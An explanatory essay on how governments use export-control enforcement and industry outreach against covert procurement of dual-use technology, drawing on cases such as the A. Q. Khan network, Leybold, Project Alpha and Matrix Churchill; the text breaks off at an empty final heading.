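# How governments use enforcement and outreach against covert acquisition of dual-use technology, from centrifuge parts to AI chips

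## Covert procurement and the two ways governments answer it

Dual-use technology is equipment, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A machine tool can cut turbine blades for an airliner or parts for a missile, and a chip can train a translation program or a targeting system. Industrial states limit foreign sales of this technology through export controls, which require the seller to get a government licence for certain goods, buyers and uses. A state that expects a refusal may turn to covert procurement, which means trying to buy the goods anyway while hiding who they are for. The front companies, brokers, freight forwarders and insiders who carry it out form a procurement network.

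Covert procurement is old and common. The Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade* (Salisbury, 2013) cites a count of ten states that had bought covertly for their nuclear programmes, including Argentina, Israel, Iraq and Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who bought for Pakistan's programme, rarely approached manufacturers himself. Fischer (2014) recounts in *Counterproliferation* that he used middlemen with front companies and false destinations. Smugglers have since used the same methods to obtain AI servers, because US rules now restrict who may buy advanced compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models.

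Governments respond to covert procurement with enforcement and engagement. Enforcement includes monitoring, inspections, seizures, penalties and prosecutions. Engagement includes briefings, advice and the exchange of information between government and the companies or universities that hold the technology. Each depends on information that the other produces, and each can make the other less effective.

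### One order for eight pumps

In a hypothetical case, a forty-person firm in Ohio makes vacuum pumps that its customers use to freeze-dry food and coat glass. The pumps would also work in a uranium enrichment plant. A trading company in Dubai emails to ask for eight of them for a client in Oman that packs dried fruit. The client exists only on paper. The real end user, meaning whoever will finally hold the pumps, is a weapons programme in a country to which the United States would never license them, and the real end use is enrichment.

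The Dubai company is a front with a website and a rented desk. It sends a false end-user certificate, a signed form on which the supposed client states what it will do with the goods. A different company, in Hong Kong, pays. The forwarder has instructions to deliver the crates to a warehouse in a free-trade zone, where someone will relabel them and ship them onward. This last step is called diversion, which means moving an item, computing capacity or knowledge to an unauthorised user or use.

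Many people could notice signs of a covert purchase. The pump maker may wonder why a fruit packer wants seals that resist a corrosive gas but has no interest in installation or training. The bank sees a payer with no role in the contract, but it checks names against blacklists, and Salisbury points out that lists alone cannot expose a front company. The forwarder can see that the delivery address belongs to another forwarder. A customs officer sees a declaration for industrial pumps, one of thousands that week. An intelligence service may know that the weapons programme is short of pumps and that a certain man in Dubai buys for it, but not which pump makers he has written to. The service and the maker have had no contact, so neither can match the buyer's name to the unusual order.

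### What the law controls

Control lists specify which items need a licence. Four groups of supplier states negotiate most of these lists: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Each member then writes the lists into its own export law, and Fischer notes that this step makes prosecution possible. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Members of the European Union share a common regulation, and Héau (2025) reports in *The EU Research Security Initiative* that a growing number have added national controls on fields such as advanced semiconductors and quantum computers.

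No list can cover everything a weapons programme needs. Most large factories use industrial control systems, so it would be impractical to license every system because a few secret sites want some. Buyers know this, and every nuclear-related case that the United Nations panel on Iran investigated for its 2013 report involved at least some items outside the Security Council's list, according to the same Arms Control Association article. States therefore add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the item is meant for a forbidden end use. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *When Loopholes Create Liability Pitfalls* warns that exporters who think only about lists of goods and customers miss these provisions.

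BIS also controls exports by recipient. Its Entity List names foreign parties to whom a seller may need a licence to send even ordinary products. Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). The software was a commercial product in the least restricted class. The alleged violations arose from who received it, including Huawei's Japanese subsidiary, and BIS also counted automatic updates delivered after the sale. Selling through distributors did not protect Lambda, because the transaction documents identified the final customer.

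Whether a catch-all control applies can therefore depend on what the seller knows. If it applied only when sellers were certain, firms would benefit from not asking questions. The US definition of knowledge, which BIS (2024) repeats in its guidance to industry, therefore includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer knowledge from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. This makes red flags important. A red flag is a sign in a transaction that obliges or should prompt a seller to ask more before shipping, such as the fruit packer's seals. A buyer's ownership can also be a red flag. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) explains that in September 2025 BIS told exporters to look harder at buyers in which a listed party holds a significant minority stake or with which it shares board members. Two months later BIS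 suspended the rule behind that guidance for a year.

Goods are easier to control than intangible transfers, which pass on controlled knowledge through teaching, email, remote access or joint research. If the Ohio firm emails its seal drawings to Dubai, it has exported them. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Letting an engineer from a restricted country study the drawings in Ohio may therefore require a licence, even though nothing crosses a border for customs to inspect.

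### Who does what

Several agencies divide the work, and they divide it differently in different countries.

| Task | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the networks | CIA and other intelligence agencies abroad, FBI at home | MI6, MI5 and GCHQ |
| Deciding on licences | BIS | Export Controls Joint Unit |
| Stopping goods at the border | Customs and Border Protection | Border Force |
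| Investigating offences | BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, FBI, Homeland Security Investigations | HM Revenue and Customs |
| Prosecuting | Justice Department | Crown Prosecution Service |

Three American agencies, including the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, can investigate the same shipment. The FBI, which has run a Counterproliferation Center since 2011, treats such cases as counterintelligence, while Homeland Security Investigations has managed a coordination centre that passes information between law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Fischer asked whether anyone is in charge of the American system and answered "somewhat". In Britain, the Foreign Office led the whole effort under the *National Counter Proliferation Strategy to 2020*, which covered both controlling access to technology and disrupting the networks that evade those controls.

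The difference exporters feel most is where they go for advice. In the United States, BIS licenses, advises, investigates and fines. When it asks a company to watch for a suspicious buyer, the company is told to call the local enforcement field office for guidance. A British exporter takes licensing questions to one body and answers to another if something has gone wrong. The two bodies share information, so the separation is only partial, but it makes asking for advice a little less daunting.

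### What enforcement needs, and where it fails

An enforcement case needs evidence of who ordered the goods, who paid, where the goods went and what the accused knew. Much of that evidence is abroad, so BIS sends officers on end-use checks, official visits to confirm that an exported item is where the paperwork says it is and is being used as stated. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 took place before shipment. The other 97 per cent came too late to stop an item from leaving, though they could establish that it had gone missing. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* points out that when officers cannot complete a check, this affects the exporter's ability to ship, whatever the foreign customer has done.

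According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, civil and criminal penalties rose from roughly $16 million in calendar year 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. This increase is weak evidence of damage to procurement networks. A single settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the year's $108 million in administrative penalties. Cadence is a seller based in the United States, while most people who place covert orders live beyond the reach of U.S. authorities.

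This is the typical failure of enforcement. Fischer observes that prosecution usually comes after a country has acquired the part or taken substantial steps to get it, and that a buyer who never travels to a state willing to extradite him may never stand trial. Her example is Milad Jafari. American prosecutors indicted him in 2010 on several export charges, and years later the Justice Department's list of cases showed no sentence for him. Governments can act earlier by seizing goods in transit, but they have to know which ship to stop. After either a prosecution or a seizure, the weapons programme can send another agent to another supplier.

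### What engagement needs, and where it fails

Engagement tries to stop covert purchases before the sale. Officials visit firms, run seminars, publish guidance and pass on warnings. If engagement works, firms also tell officials about the enquiries they receive. Without those reports, the government does not learn who is buying, and firms get only rules they could have read online.

The firms that most need a government visit are hard to reach. The makers of what Salisbury, writing for the Arms Control Association, calls choke-point items (special alloys, vacuum components, precision machine tools) are often small companies with little money or time for compliance. In a 2009 British government survey of more than 500 exporters, 82 per cent put compliance costs at 1 to 10 per cent of revenue and 12 per cent put them higher. Firms often get little useful information in return. When Salisbury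 wrote, the only list of risky parties that the British government gave exporters covered entities in Iran, where any exporter would already be careful. Officials avoided naming the transit countries where the deception actually happens, for diplomatic reasons. As a result, firms can attend a government seminar and still fill a suspicious pump order without questioning it.

Outreach can also lapse. In March 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, urged staff in a closed meeting to limit their conversations with exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025). That account is second-hand, but later ones agree with it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that the agency's public engagement and licensing speed had both fallen,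 and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and talks less to industry. BIS asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, a rise of 91.5 per cent, but according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the agency's accompanying statement contains nothing about building up outreach or guidance.

Slow licensing is part of the same problem. In a July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its ranking Democrat and a critic of the agency's leadership, put the average processing time at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. By law, an exporter who cannot explain a red flag must either drop the sale or apply for a licence. If the application takes two months, a cautious firm loses the customer either way, so firms are more tempted to decide that the red flag has been explained.

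### Letters, disclosures and reports

Governments use three instruments to pass information from one track to the other. The most direct is a letter to a particular firm. The strongest American version is the "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a company that it now needs a licence to send a named item to a named party or place. The letter itself creates the licence requirement, so a company that ships without one breaks the regulations just as if the item had been on a control list, and it can no longer plead ignorance.

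BIS also uses milder measures. It sends a "red flag" letter to warn a company that one of its customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item before, and the company must resolve that doubt before filling another order. It makes a Project Guardian request to ask a firm or university to watch for a certain buyer or product enquiry, hold any matching order and call BIS. It sends a "supplier list" letter to name suspect foreign parties, whether or not the recipient has dealt with them, and ask the recipient to look for red flags. A firm that answers a Guardian request earns credit in any later case against it, even an unrelated one. Shipping despite a red flag that BIS has pointed out counts against the firm.

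The same letter thus serves as both help and a threat. More than twenty American companies received letters listing over 600 foreign parties that had kept selling dual-use goods to Russia. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, this arguably put the recipients on notice of a high probability of diversion. BIS's own guidance on supplier lists is less strict, but a compliance officer who receives the list has to plan for the stricter reading because a prosecutor may adopt it.

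In a voluntary self-disclosure, a firm reports to the government that it may have broken the rules. BIS used to reward disclosure with a lower penalty but did not punish firms for staying silent. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a rule issued that September, made a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation grounds for a heavier penalty. For minor violations, it created a fast track in which firms submit a short written account and generally get an answer within 60 days. The rule also removed a cap on penalties for firms that disclosed. Previously, a company that disclosed a non-egregious violation on a $100 million transaction faced at most $125,000. The statute allows up to twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million in this case. BIS says it will still reduce penalties where circumstances warrant, but a firm deciding whether to disclose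 now has to trust that discretion.

Disclosures rose while BIS was announcing the new policy in memoranda. In fiscal 2023 it received 80 per cent more disclosures of serious violations than the year before, and 33 per cent more reports by companies about others, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*. But the official responsible for the policy was promoting these figures, and Washington had greatly widened its controls on Russia and China in 2022, so companies had more rules they could break.

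Bosch is the best recent test of what a company gains by disclosing its own violations. Two of the German company's subsidiaries outside the United States sold more than $70 million of sensor products and software to Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024 without the required American licence. National Law Review's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination* reports that other companies had several times pointed to the rule that might apply, and that Bosch missed the hints. Once it understood, it stopped the sales and reported itself. In June 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute. It applied a three-month-old policy that promises not to prosecute companies that disclose violations, cooperate and remedy the harm, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

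According to Mondaq's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination*, Bosch still gave up its $11.4 million profit and paid BIS a $36.2 million fine, with part of the first sum credited against the second. The fine alone was more than three times the profit. The decision protects no individual employee, and, as Mondaq's *Justice Department Declination Of Prosecution Reinforces Positive Impact Of Self-Disclosure* stresses, prosecutors may reopen the case if new information emerges. Disclosure on these terms is worthwhile for a multinational that expects to be discovered sooner or later. A small firm may decide differently if its managers would face charges themselves and it thinks discovery is unlikely. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, concluded from another case, in which BIS fined a company that had disclosed, that companies may prefer to handle such matters internally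 if officials punish disclosure more aggressively.

The remaining instrument is a firm's report of an odd enquiry. The firm declines the enquiry or puts it on hold, then tells the authorities, though it has broken no rule and usually has no duty to report. Its report gives an intelligence service the information it most lacks, which is what a network wants, which name it is using, and which supplier it has approached, before anything has shipped.

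### What each side risks by talking

Eight pumps may be a good part of the Ohio firm's profit for the quarter, and if the firm refuses the order, a competitor abroad may accept it. Calling BIS about the Dubai company also invites questions about past dealings. If the firm sold that company four pumps last year without suspecting anything, the call would mean disclosing a possible violation of its own. Salisbury found that fear of prosecution makes firms reluctant to share suspicious enquiries even when they never filled the order.

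The intelligence service has its own reasons to stay silent. An officer must be specific to persuade the firm, but a specific warning can reveal an intercepted email or a source inside the network. If the firm believes the warning and refuses the order, the man in Dubai knows that something is wrong. He closes the company, opens another and writes to a pump maker in a country that the service does not watch. Public blacklists have the same effect on a larger scale. An American indictment of Li Fang Wei, a Chinese supplier to Iran's missile programme, listed 13 company names and eight personal aliases. The Arms Control Association article uses this example to argue that governments should teach firms to recognise suspicious behaviour and rely less on names.

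The service could instead let the order go ahead and track the pumps. It might then identify the forwarder, the paymaster and the real end user, and prosecutors might get a case. But it might also lose the crates in the free-trade zone, and the Ohio firm would have supplied a weapons programme with its own government's knowledge.

Secrecy is sometimes less justified than it looks. BIS sent its list of nearly 700 suspect suppliers only to selected companies, so other sellers could not check it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) reported that the agency declined to explain why it had not published the list. Protecting sources is an unconvincing reason, since BIS had drawn the list from commercial data and was recommending a public database that contained many of the same names.

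Salisbury proposes a neutral go-between to address the firm's half of the problem. Project Alpha, the British government-sponsored initiative he worked on, dealt with more than 300 firms and trade bodies over two years and collected data on suspicious enquiries. A university team like this can remove whatever identifies the reporting company and share the pattern with officials and other sellers. This works better for warnings than for investigations, because an official who wants the Dubai company's emails, bank details and delivery address has to ask the firm in Ohio for them, and the firm's report is then no longer anonymous.

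## The Khan network and the supplier that began reporting enquiries

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium isotope needed for reactors and bombs from the heavier one that makes up most natural uranium. An enrichment plant needs thousands of them. In the early 1970s URENCO, a consortium of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, was developing centrifuges, and its Dutch partner gave some of the engineering work to an Amsterdam laboratory called FDO, which hired Abdul Qadeer Khan in 1972.

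Khan had only a limited security clearance, but in late 1974 the project needed German design documents translated into Dutch, and he spent about two weeks helping with this at the enrichment plant in Almelo. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Frits Veerman, a colleague, noticed centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and raised the alarm. FDO moved Khan off centrifuge work in October 1975. Two months later he left for Pakistan and stayed there. He took centrifuge designs with him and knew which European companies made the special steel, the bearings and the vacuum equipment. Pakistan could not make most of these parts, so the suppliers' names were about as useful as the drawings.

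Pakistan was already buying equipment for its nuclear programme. Boureston and Russell's *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* describes how S. A. Butt, thought to be the chief buyer for Pakistan's atomic energy commission, befriended a manager at the West German firm NTG in early 1975 and gave him a list of what the programme needed. NTG sold what it could and approached other companies for the rest. In 1985 NTG exported a plant for recovering tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons, and called it a heavy-water purifier on the licence papers. Pakistani buyers also ordered parts instead of whole machines, hid critical items in long lists of useless ones, and paid inflated prices to suppliers who would ignore licence requirements.

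Khan's own network grew out of friendships. Henk Slebos had studied with him. Gotthard Lerch had been a senior manager at Leybold-Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment. Lerch brought in his friend Gerhard Wisser, who had a contact at an engineering works in South Africa. Some of these men claimed to believe in what they were doing. Bunn, in *Countering Nuclear Black Markets by Strengthening Nonproliferation Culture*, quotes Slebos as proud of having prevented several wars by helping Pakistan get the bomb. Slebos knew what the parts were for, so a government briefing on red flags would have achieved nothing with him.

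### The route of an inverter

Centrifuge motors need alternating current at a much higher frequency than the grid supplies. High-frequency inverters provide it, but they also have ordinary industrial uses. In 1978 intermediaries ordered about thirty from a British factory of the American company Emerson Electric, supposedly for a textile mill. After a member of Parliament asked about the sale, the British government put such inverters under export control.

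The network turned to Canada. Abdul Aziz Khan, a Canadian citizen of Pakistani origin, had spent time in Pakistan between 1977 and 1980 working with A. Q. Khan. He returned to Canada in 1980 and began obtaining inverters with two associates. According to Boureston and Russell, the three worked from two small stores, where they bought the goods, repackaged them and sent them to Khan's laboratory at Kahuta. An order from a Canadian shop might not have looked like an export to a supplier, and the new packaging hid the contents from anyone further along the route.

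They made nine shipments before the authorities caught them, and a court convicted them of illegal exporting. The convictions closed the route but did not bring back the inverters, and other agents carried on elsewhere. In 1981 American officials at Kennedy Airport seized a package labelled as mountaineering equipment that contained zirconium, a metal used in reactor fuel. It was on its way to a retired Pakistani colonel who ran a front company.

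### Why the services waited

Western governments knew about Khan early. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, told Dutch radio in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan alone in 1975 and again in 1986, so that it could follow him and learn more. This is one politician's recollection, up to thirty years after the events. An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not properly received the summons.

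The United States also had a political reason for restraint. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, it needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance, and an open dispute over Khan would have put that route at risk.

West German inaction had less to do with strategy. Researchers at the Frankfurt peace institute PRIF found that key officials showed little interest in following up leads from foreign intelligence agencies. Until the early 1990s some of the exports were not crimes, because the licensing rules covered only listed goods. According to Boureston and Russell, the foreign ministry passed on American reports about transfers to Pakistan, but the economics ministry let the exports continue. Prosecutors did win some cases. In 1985 a court convicted Albrecht Migule, a businessman who, according to Science for Peace's *A Nuclear Watergate*, had smuggled an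 entire uranium conversion plant to Pakistan.

Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry into British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction gives the best official account of a decision to wait. By 2000 British analysts believed that Khan was supplying a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By 2002 they knew that he had production in Malaysia and associates running the business from Dubai. The agencies waited because they wanted to find the rest of the network and learn what his other customers had bought. In early 2003 they concluded that letting him continue had become too dangerous.

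That October, officials diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to the Italian port of Taranto and removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A Malaysian factory called SCOPE had made the parts. It had never handled nuclear technology, and Bunn writes that its people thought they were supplying the oil industry. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

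By then Iran had been receiving centrifuge drawings and parts since 1987, North Korea had obtained centrifuges, and Libya had a warhead design. These count against waiting only if earlier arrests would have prevented them. If the Dutch had imprisoned Khan in 1975, Pakistan would still have had Butt and his suppliers, but it is hard to see who else would have built the export business. The case for waiting is much stronger for the last three years, because arresting one or two brokers in 2000 would have warned the others, and the agencies would not have known which ship to stop. Libya had opened talks with London and Washington months before the seizure, so the seizure was not the only reason it gave up its weapons programme, but it made denial pointless. The public record shows no result comparable to the seizure from the previous twenty-five years of watching.

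Waiting also made prosecution harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, gave Switzerland a list of firms and people suspected of supplying Iran and Libya. Swissinfo's *Swiss deny being soft on nuclear exports* reported that Swiss authorities were investigating two companies and 15 individuals. The list included Friedrich Tinner, an engineer whom the IAEA had scrutinised twice before. But Tinner and his two sons had also worked with the CIA, and in 2007 the Swiss government destroyed much of the evidence, including weapon designs. A Swiss court convicted all three in 2012, but none had to return to prison.

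Pakistan's own purchasing continued after Khan's fall. *Illicit Trafficking Challenges* (Russell and Boureston, 2012) describes Nadeem Akhtar, a Pakistani citizen who worked with associates in the United States between 2005 and 2010 to buy valves, switching gear and calibration equipment. The group undervalued the goods, described them falsely and used businesses in Dubai and the United States to hide the end user. These methods were already in use in the 1970s, and they still depended on sellers not asking questions.

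### Leybold

Leybold, Lerch's former employer, became the best-known example of a seller that started questioning its buyers. In the 1970s and 1980s it had supplied the nuclear programmes of Pakistan, Iraq and South Africa. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors traced two Leybold electron-beam welders to Iraq's secret centrifuge programme. Leybold's American subsidiary had sent a third welder to the Iraqi military in 1988, and a US Attorney in Connecticut opened a criminal investigation.

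How much Leybold knew is disputed. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) records the company's claim that the staff involved did not know what the welders were for. Inspectors had suspected that two of the welders had special fittings for centrifuge rotors, but they called the company's explanation plausible after seeing its evidence. *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002) is harsher about a separate deal, citing an Iraqi trip report which indicates that Leybold officials knew a foundry Iraq wanted would make uranium metal for weapons. Iraq did not buy a foundry from Leybold, and neither the German nor the American investigations led to a successful prosecution.

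By then the company was losing business in Japan and the United States because of the publicity. In October 1990 it installed new management, which fired several people, one of them very senior. The company opened a central export control office in May 1991. In March 1992 the board announced the Leybold Charter, which put non-proliferation ahead of commercial interests and barred even legal sales if the company had reason to believe they would help a nuclear weapons programme in certain countries.

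Sales staff had to complete a form at each stage of an order, from the first quotation to shipment. One form had 26 questions, including whether an intermediary was involved, whether the customer refused to describe the larger project, and whether Leybold's engineers would have access to the rest of the plant. The shipping department could not release anything, even to a customer in Germany, without the export office's signature. New German law also made a named executive personally accountable for a firm's exports, and at Leybold this was the chief executive, Horst Heidsieck.

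By 1993 the office had dealt with about 3,500 export cases and refused many orders. That figure counts internal reviews, not reports to the government. Some refusals were expensive. In 1992, on strong advice from American officials, Leybold declined to start up a furnace it had already sold to India's nuclear fuel complex, and it later paid India a substantial penalty. It also told Israel's Soreq nuclear research centre that it would no longer supply spare parts for about 100 pumps, although German law allowed the sale. Albright puts the lost business at tens of millions of marks.

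Bunn writes that Leybold also began to exchange information with the German and American authorities. They regularly gave it the names of suspected front companies, and it told them about suspicious enquiries. Its database could match requests that arrived under different names. After Leybold refused an export to India, a trading company in Bangkok asked for the same item. Leybold refused again, and then a firm in Moscow asked for it. The head of the export office said that this happened "more than once". Such a sequence connects three apparently unrelated buyers and suggests that the programme still lacks the item.

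Bunn calls the exchange fruitful for both the company and the governments, but neither he nor Albright names an arrest or seizure that resulted from it. Leybold also wanted more information than the governments gave it. Neither Germany nor the United States had a central database of front companies and suspect end users, and much of what they knew was classified, so Leybold sometimes had to decide about a customer without information that its own government held.

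Reporting did not always help the firm that reported. Albright and Gray mention Consarc, a New Jersey furnace maker that warned the US Commerce Department that furnaces it was building for Iraq might be used in weapons work, but still had trouble over the contract.

Leybold kept its policy. Lewis (2007), in *Detecting & Thwarting Proliferation Networks*, recounts a 2007 conference at which Leybold's export control executive, Ralf Wirtz, showed pictures of Iraqi enrichment equipment alongside the sort of pump the company had sold to Iraq. Ten years later Leybold was still sending customers a letter, *Erklärung des Endverwenders* (2017), explaining why it wanted an end-user declaration.

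Enforcement and embarrassment were the main reasons Leybold began reporting enquiries. The American investigation produced no conviction, but it threatened the company's largest markets when customers were already leaving. Toshiba changed for similar reasons after a subsidiary falsified papers to ship precision machine tools to the Soviet Union. In Bunn's view, companies usually need a shock of this kind before they reform, but governments can hardly create one for every supplier.

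### Project Alpha

Project Alpha, the King's College London initiative for which Salisbury worked, tried to recruit firms before anything had gone wrong. It began in the spring of 2011, according to Bowen's *The Private Sector as a Non-Proliferation Asset*, and Ian Stewart ran it day to day. In *Antiproliferation* (2012), Stewart argued that almost all firms will avoid direct involvement with weapons programmes if they can, but often lack the systems, expertise and information to recognise trade that supplies such programmes. He wanted governments to form partnerships with firms, and third parties to help.

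In his slides *'Catch-All' and End Use Controls*, Stewart calls catch-all controls reactive, because an official can stop an unlisted item only after learning about a particular sale. That information has to come from intelligence or a company. Britain was one of the first countries to introduce such a control, in the 1980s, because of Iraq's chemical weapons.

The project asked companies to screen customers, collect and vet suspicious enquiries, give the security agencies information about illicit procurement attempts, and press their own suppliers to do the same. These requests became the guidelines of Partners Against Proliferation. King's College London's *Open invitation to participate in the partners against proliferation initiative* (2014) invited any firm willing to work towards the guidelines to join. Membership was free. Partners had to show one another at least once a year how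 they were applying the guidelines, and the board could, by a two-thirds vote, exclude a firm that broke export law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published an earlier version of the guidelines as an example of good practice.

Bowen says that British firms usually help when the government asks, and that some also hold information nobody has asked for, such as the identities and methods of suspicious buyers. One of Project Alpha's case studies concerned MKS Instruments, an American maker of pressure gauges for vacuum systems. MKS had licences to export its gauges to a Chinese distributor, but some ended up in Iran's centrifuge programme. The end-user undertaking was false. A licence application would not have revealed the problem, but the company's own records helped to reconstruct what had happened. MKS then redesigned its deliveries to prevent a repeat, and Project Alpha used the company's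 experience to teach other firms.

Project Alpha's lessons are mainly about access to information. Neither Bowen nor the Arms Control Association article on the project's first two years gives a number for the suspicious enquiries it collected or for any purchases stopped as a result. Bunn thinks governments should go further than the project's promise of anonymity and free companies from any liability they incur by handing over information on suspicious enquiries. Firms would probably report more under that rule, though prosecutors would need to exclude sellers who had knowingly filled the orders from this protection.

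### Counting reports

The nearest thing to a regular public count comes from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees companies that hold classified contracts. These companies must report suspicious contacts, and they filed nearly 24,000 reports in fiscal 2021, according to HSToday. In August 2025 the agency's director, David Cattler, put the previous year's total at more than 32,000 and said the agency considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious (ALXnow, *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference*, 2025). Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries* quotes another DCSA official, who gave figures of 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports.

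The two officials may have been using different years or different tests of what counts as serious. Their figures imply that between about a tenth and a sixth of reports prove serious. The agency oversees 13,000 facilities, so 32,000 reports a year is about two and a half per facility.

These numbers show that companies will report in large volumes when they have a duty to do so, a form to fill in and an agency that reads it. The reports also give officials a picture of what foreign buyers and spies want. But most of the contacts may have nothing to do with buying equipment. In one DCSA breakdown by method, approaches to experts, including offers of paid consulting, made up 21 per cent, and the exploitation of partnerships and supplier relationships made up 16 per cent. The system also doesn't cover a maker of vacuum pumps that does no classified work. According to another Arms Control Association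 article, most ordinary dual-use sellers will decline a suspicious request, but regulators have few tools for collecting such requests. Banks, by comparison, already send the US Treasury reports of suspicious transactions.

Such counts don't measure how many purchases were prevented. The requests that reached Leybold from India, Bangkok and Moscow would count as three reports, though all were for the same item. Leybold refused all three, but India might still have obtained the item from another seller. Bunn asks whether more reports mean a worse problem or a better reporting system, and an increase of a third since 2021 could reflect either. A fall could mean that buyers have learned to look respectable.

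To show that a report prevented anything, officials would have to find out whether the buyer got the item elsewhere and, if so, how much later, at what price and of what quality. An intelligence service already watching the buyer might know, but it would seldom publish the answer because that would reveal how it knew.

### The firms that do not report

Despite what Leybold did, engagement may not reach the right people. Large firms have compliance staff and can afford to lose one contract. A small supplier may not know that its product has a weapons use, and a trader may prefer not to know. If only the large firms report enquiries, networks will buy from the small suppliers and traders. The Arms Control Association article also concedes that the big defence and aerospace companies with the best compliance programmes are less likely targets, because they sell large finished products instead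 of the components that smugglers want.

Even large exporters are less careful than this objection implies. Fuhrmann (2006), in *Industry and Nonproliferation*, cites a 2000 survey in which 22 per cent of leading American exporters of high-tech goods had no compliance programme, and 81 per cent of respondents blamed violations on ignorance of the rules.

Small firms can also be vulnerable in ways that advice will not fix. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert who had left his employer after being passed over for promotion, set up a tiny company and was often short of work. Boureston and Russell recount that Iraqi buyers treated him with the respect he felt he deserved. He sold them rotors and classified blueprints. H+H Metalform, a young German machine builder, could not get bank credit, so it accepted an Iraqi offer to buy half the company. Officials could not have expected it to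 report its part-owner after that. H+H sold Iraq about $25 million of equipment for rockets and missiles, and it obtained German export permits for nearly all of it by claiming civilian uses such as lamp-posts.

Project Alpha's response is to work through the supply chain. Large aerospace and defence companies buy from the small makers of special alloys and electronics that procurement networks target, and they can require export controls and reporting as a condition of business. Bunn expects small firms in emerging markets to comply if their biggest customers insist. This approach suits a metal producer that depends on orders from aircraft makers. It would put much less pressure on a factory such as SCOPE, whose customer for the centrifuge parts was the Khan network, or on a Dubai trader whose business depends on customers who want no questions asked.

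Traders need a legal duty to run compliance programmes. According to Fuhrmann, Poland was the first country to require every business that handled controlled goods, including brokers and freight forwarders, to adopt a programme certified by the government. He also suggests faster licences for firms that meet agreed standards, which would give small exporters a commercial reason to meet them. Neither measure would catch a determined smuggler, but both would leave him fewer careless people to buy from and ship through. Reaching those people takes many more visits than keeping in touch with a single supplier like Leybold. Project Alpha ran workshops in Dalian and Qingdao for Chinese producers of sensitive alloys and carbon fibre, but China reportedly had thousands of dual-use exporters at the time, with more appearing every year.

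## Failed prosecutions at Matrix Churchill and Ohkawara Kakohki

The threat of prosecution helped make Leybold report the enquiries it received. But two prosecutions of people who were already talking to the authorities collapsed. One defendant, at the British machine-tool company Matrix Churchill, had been passing information to an intelligence service. The others ran Ohkawara Kakohki, a Japanese company whose employees had answered police questions for more than a year before the arrests.

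### Matrix Churchill's two contracts

In 1987, an Iraqi-controlled company bought Matrix Churchill, an old machine-tool maker in the English Midlands. HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996), the prosecuting agency's own account, describes the two contracts behind the trial. A Chilean company, Industrias Cardoen, ordered machine tools that Iraq would use to make fuses for shells. An Iraqi state enterprise ordered others directly for the ABA project, which was to make parts for multiple rocket launchers. Matrix Churchill obtained export licences for both contracts by stating that the use was civilian.

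Paul Henderson, the managing director, was also an intelligence source. He gave the service a bundle of blueprints in October 1989 and told his contact about ABA in March 1990, but nobody connected the drawings with the project. Customs maintains that Henderson never mentioned his own company's part in either contract and never hinted that the equipment was specifically for military production. This account comes from the agency that charged him, but if it is accurate, Henderson was a useful informant about Iraq who revealed little about Matrix Churchill.

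The background to the company's false statements about civilian use also includes a meeting in January 1988, when Alan Clark, then a trade minister, discussed exports with the Machine Tools Trade Association. Newspapers later alleged that he had helped firms get around the licensing rules, which he strenuously denied. An official who had attended the meeting said that any guidance concerned dual-use machines supplied in good faith for civilian production.

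### Why Customs prosecuted

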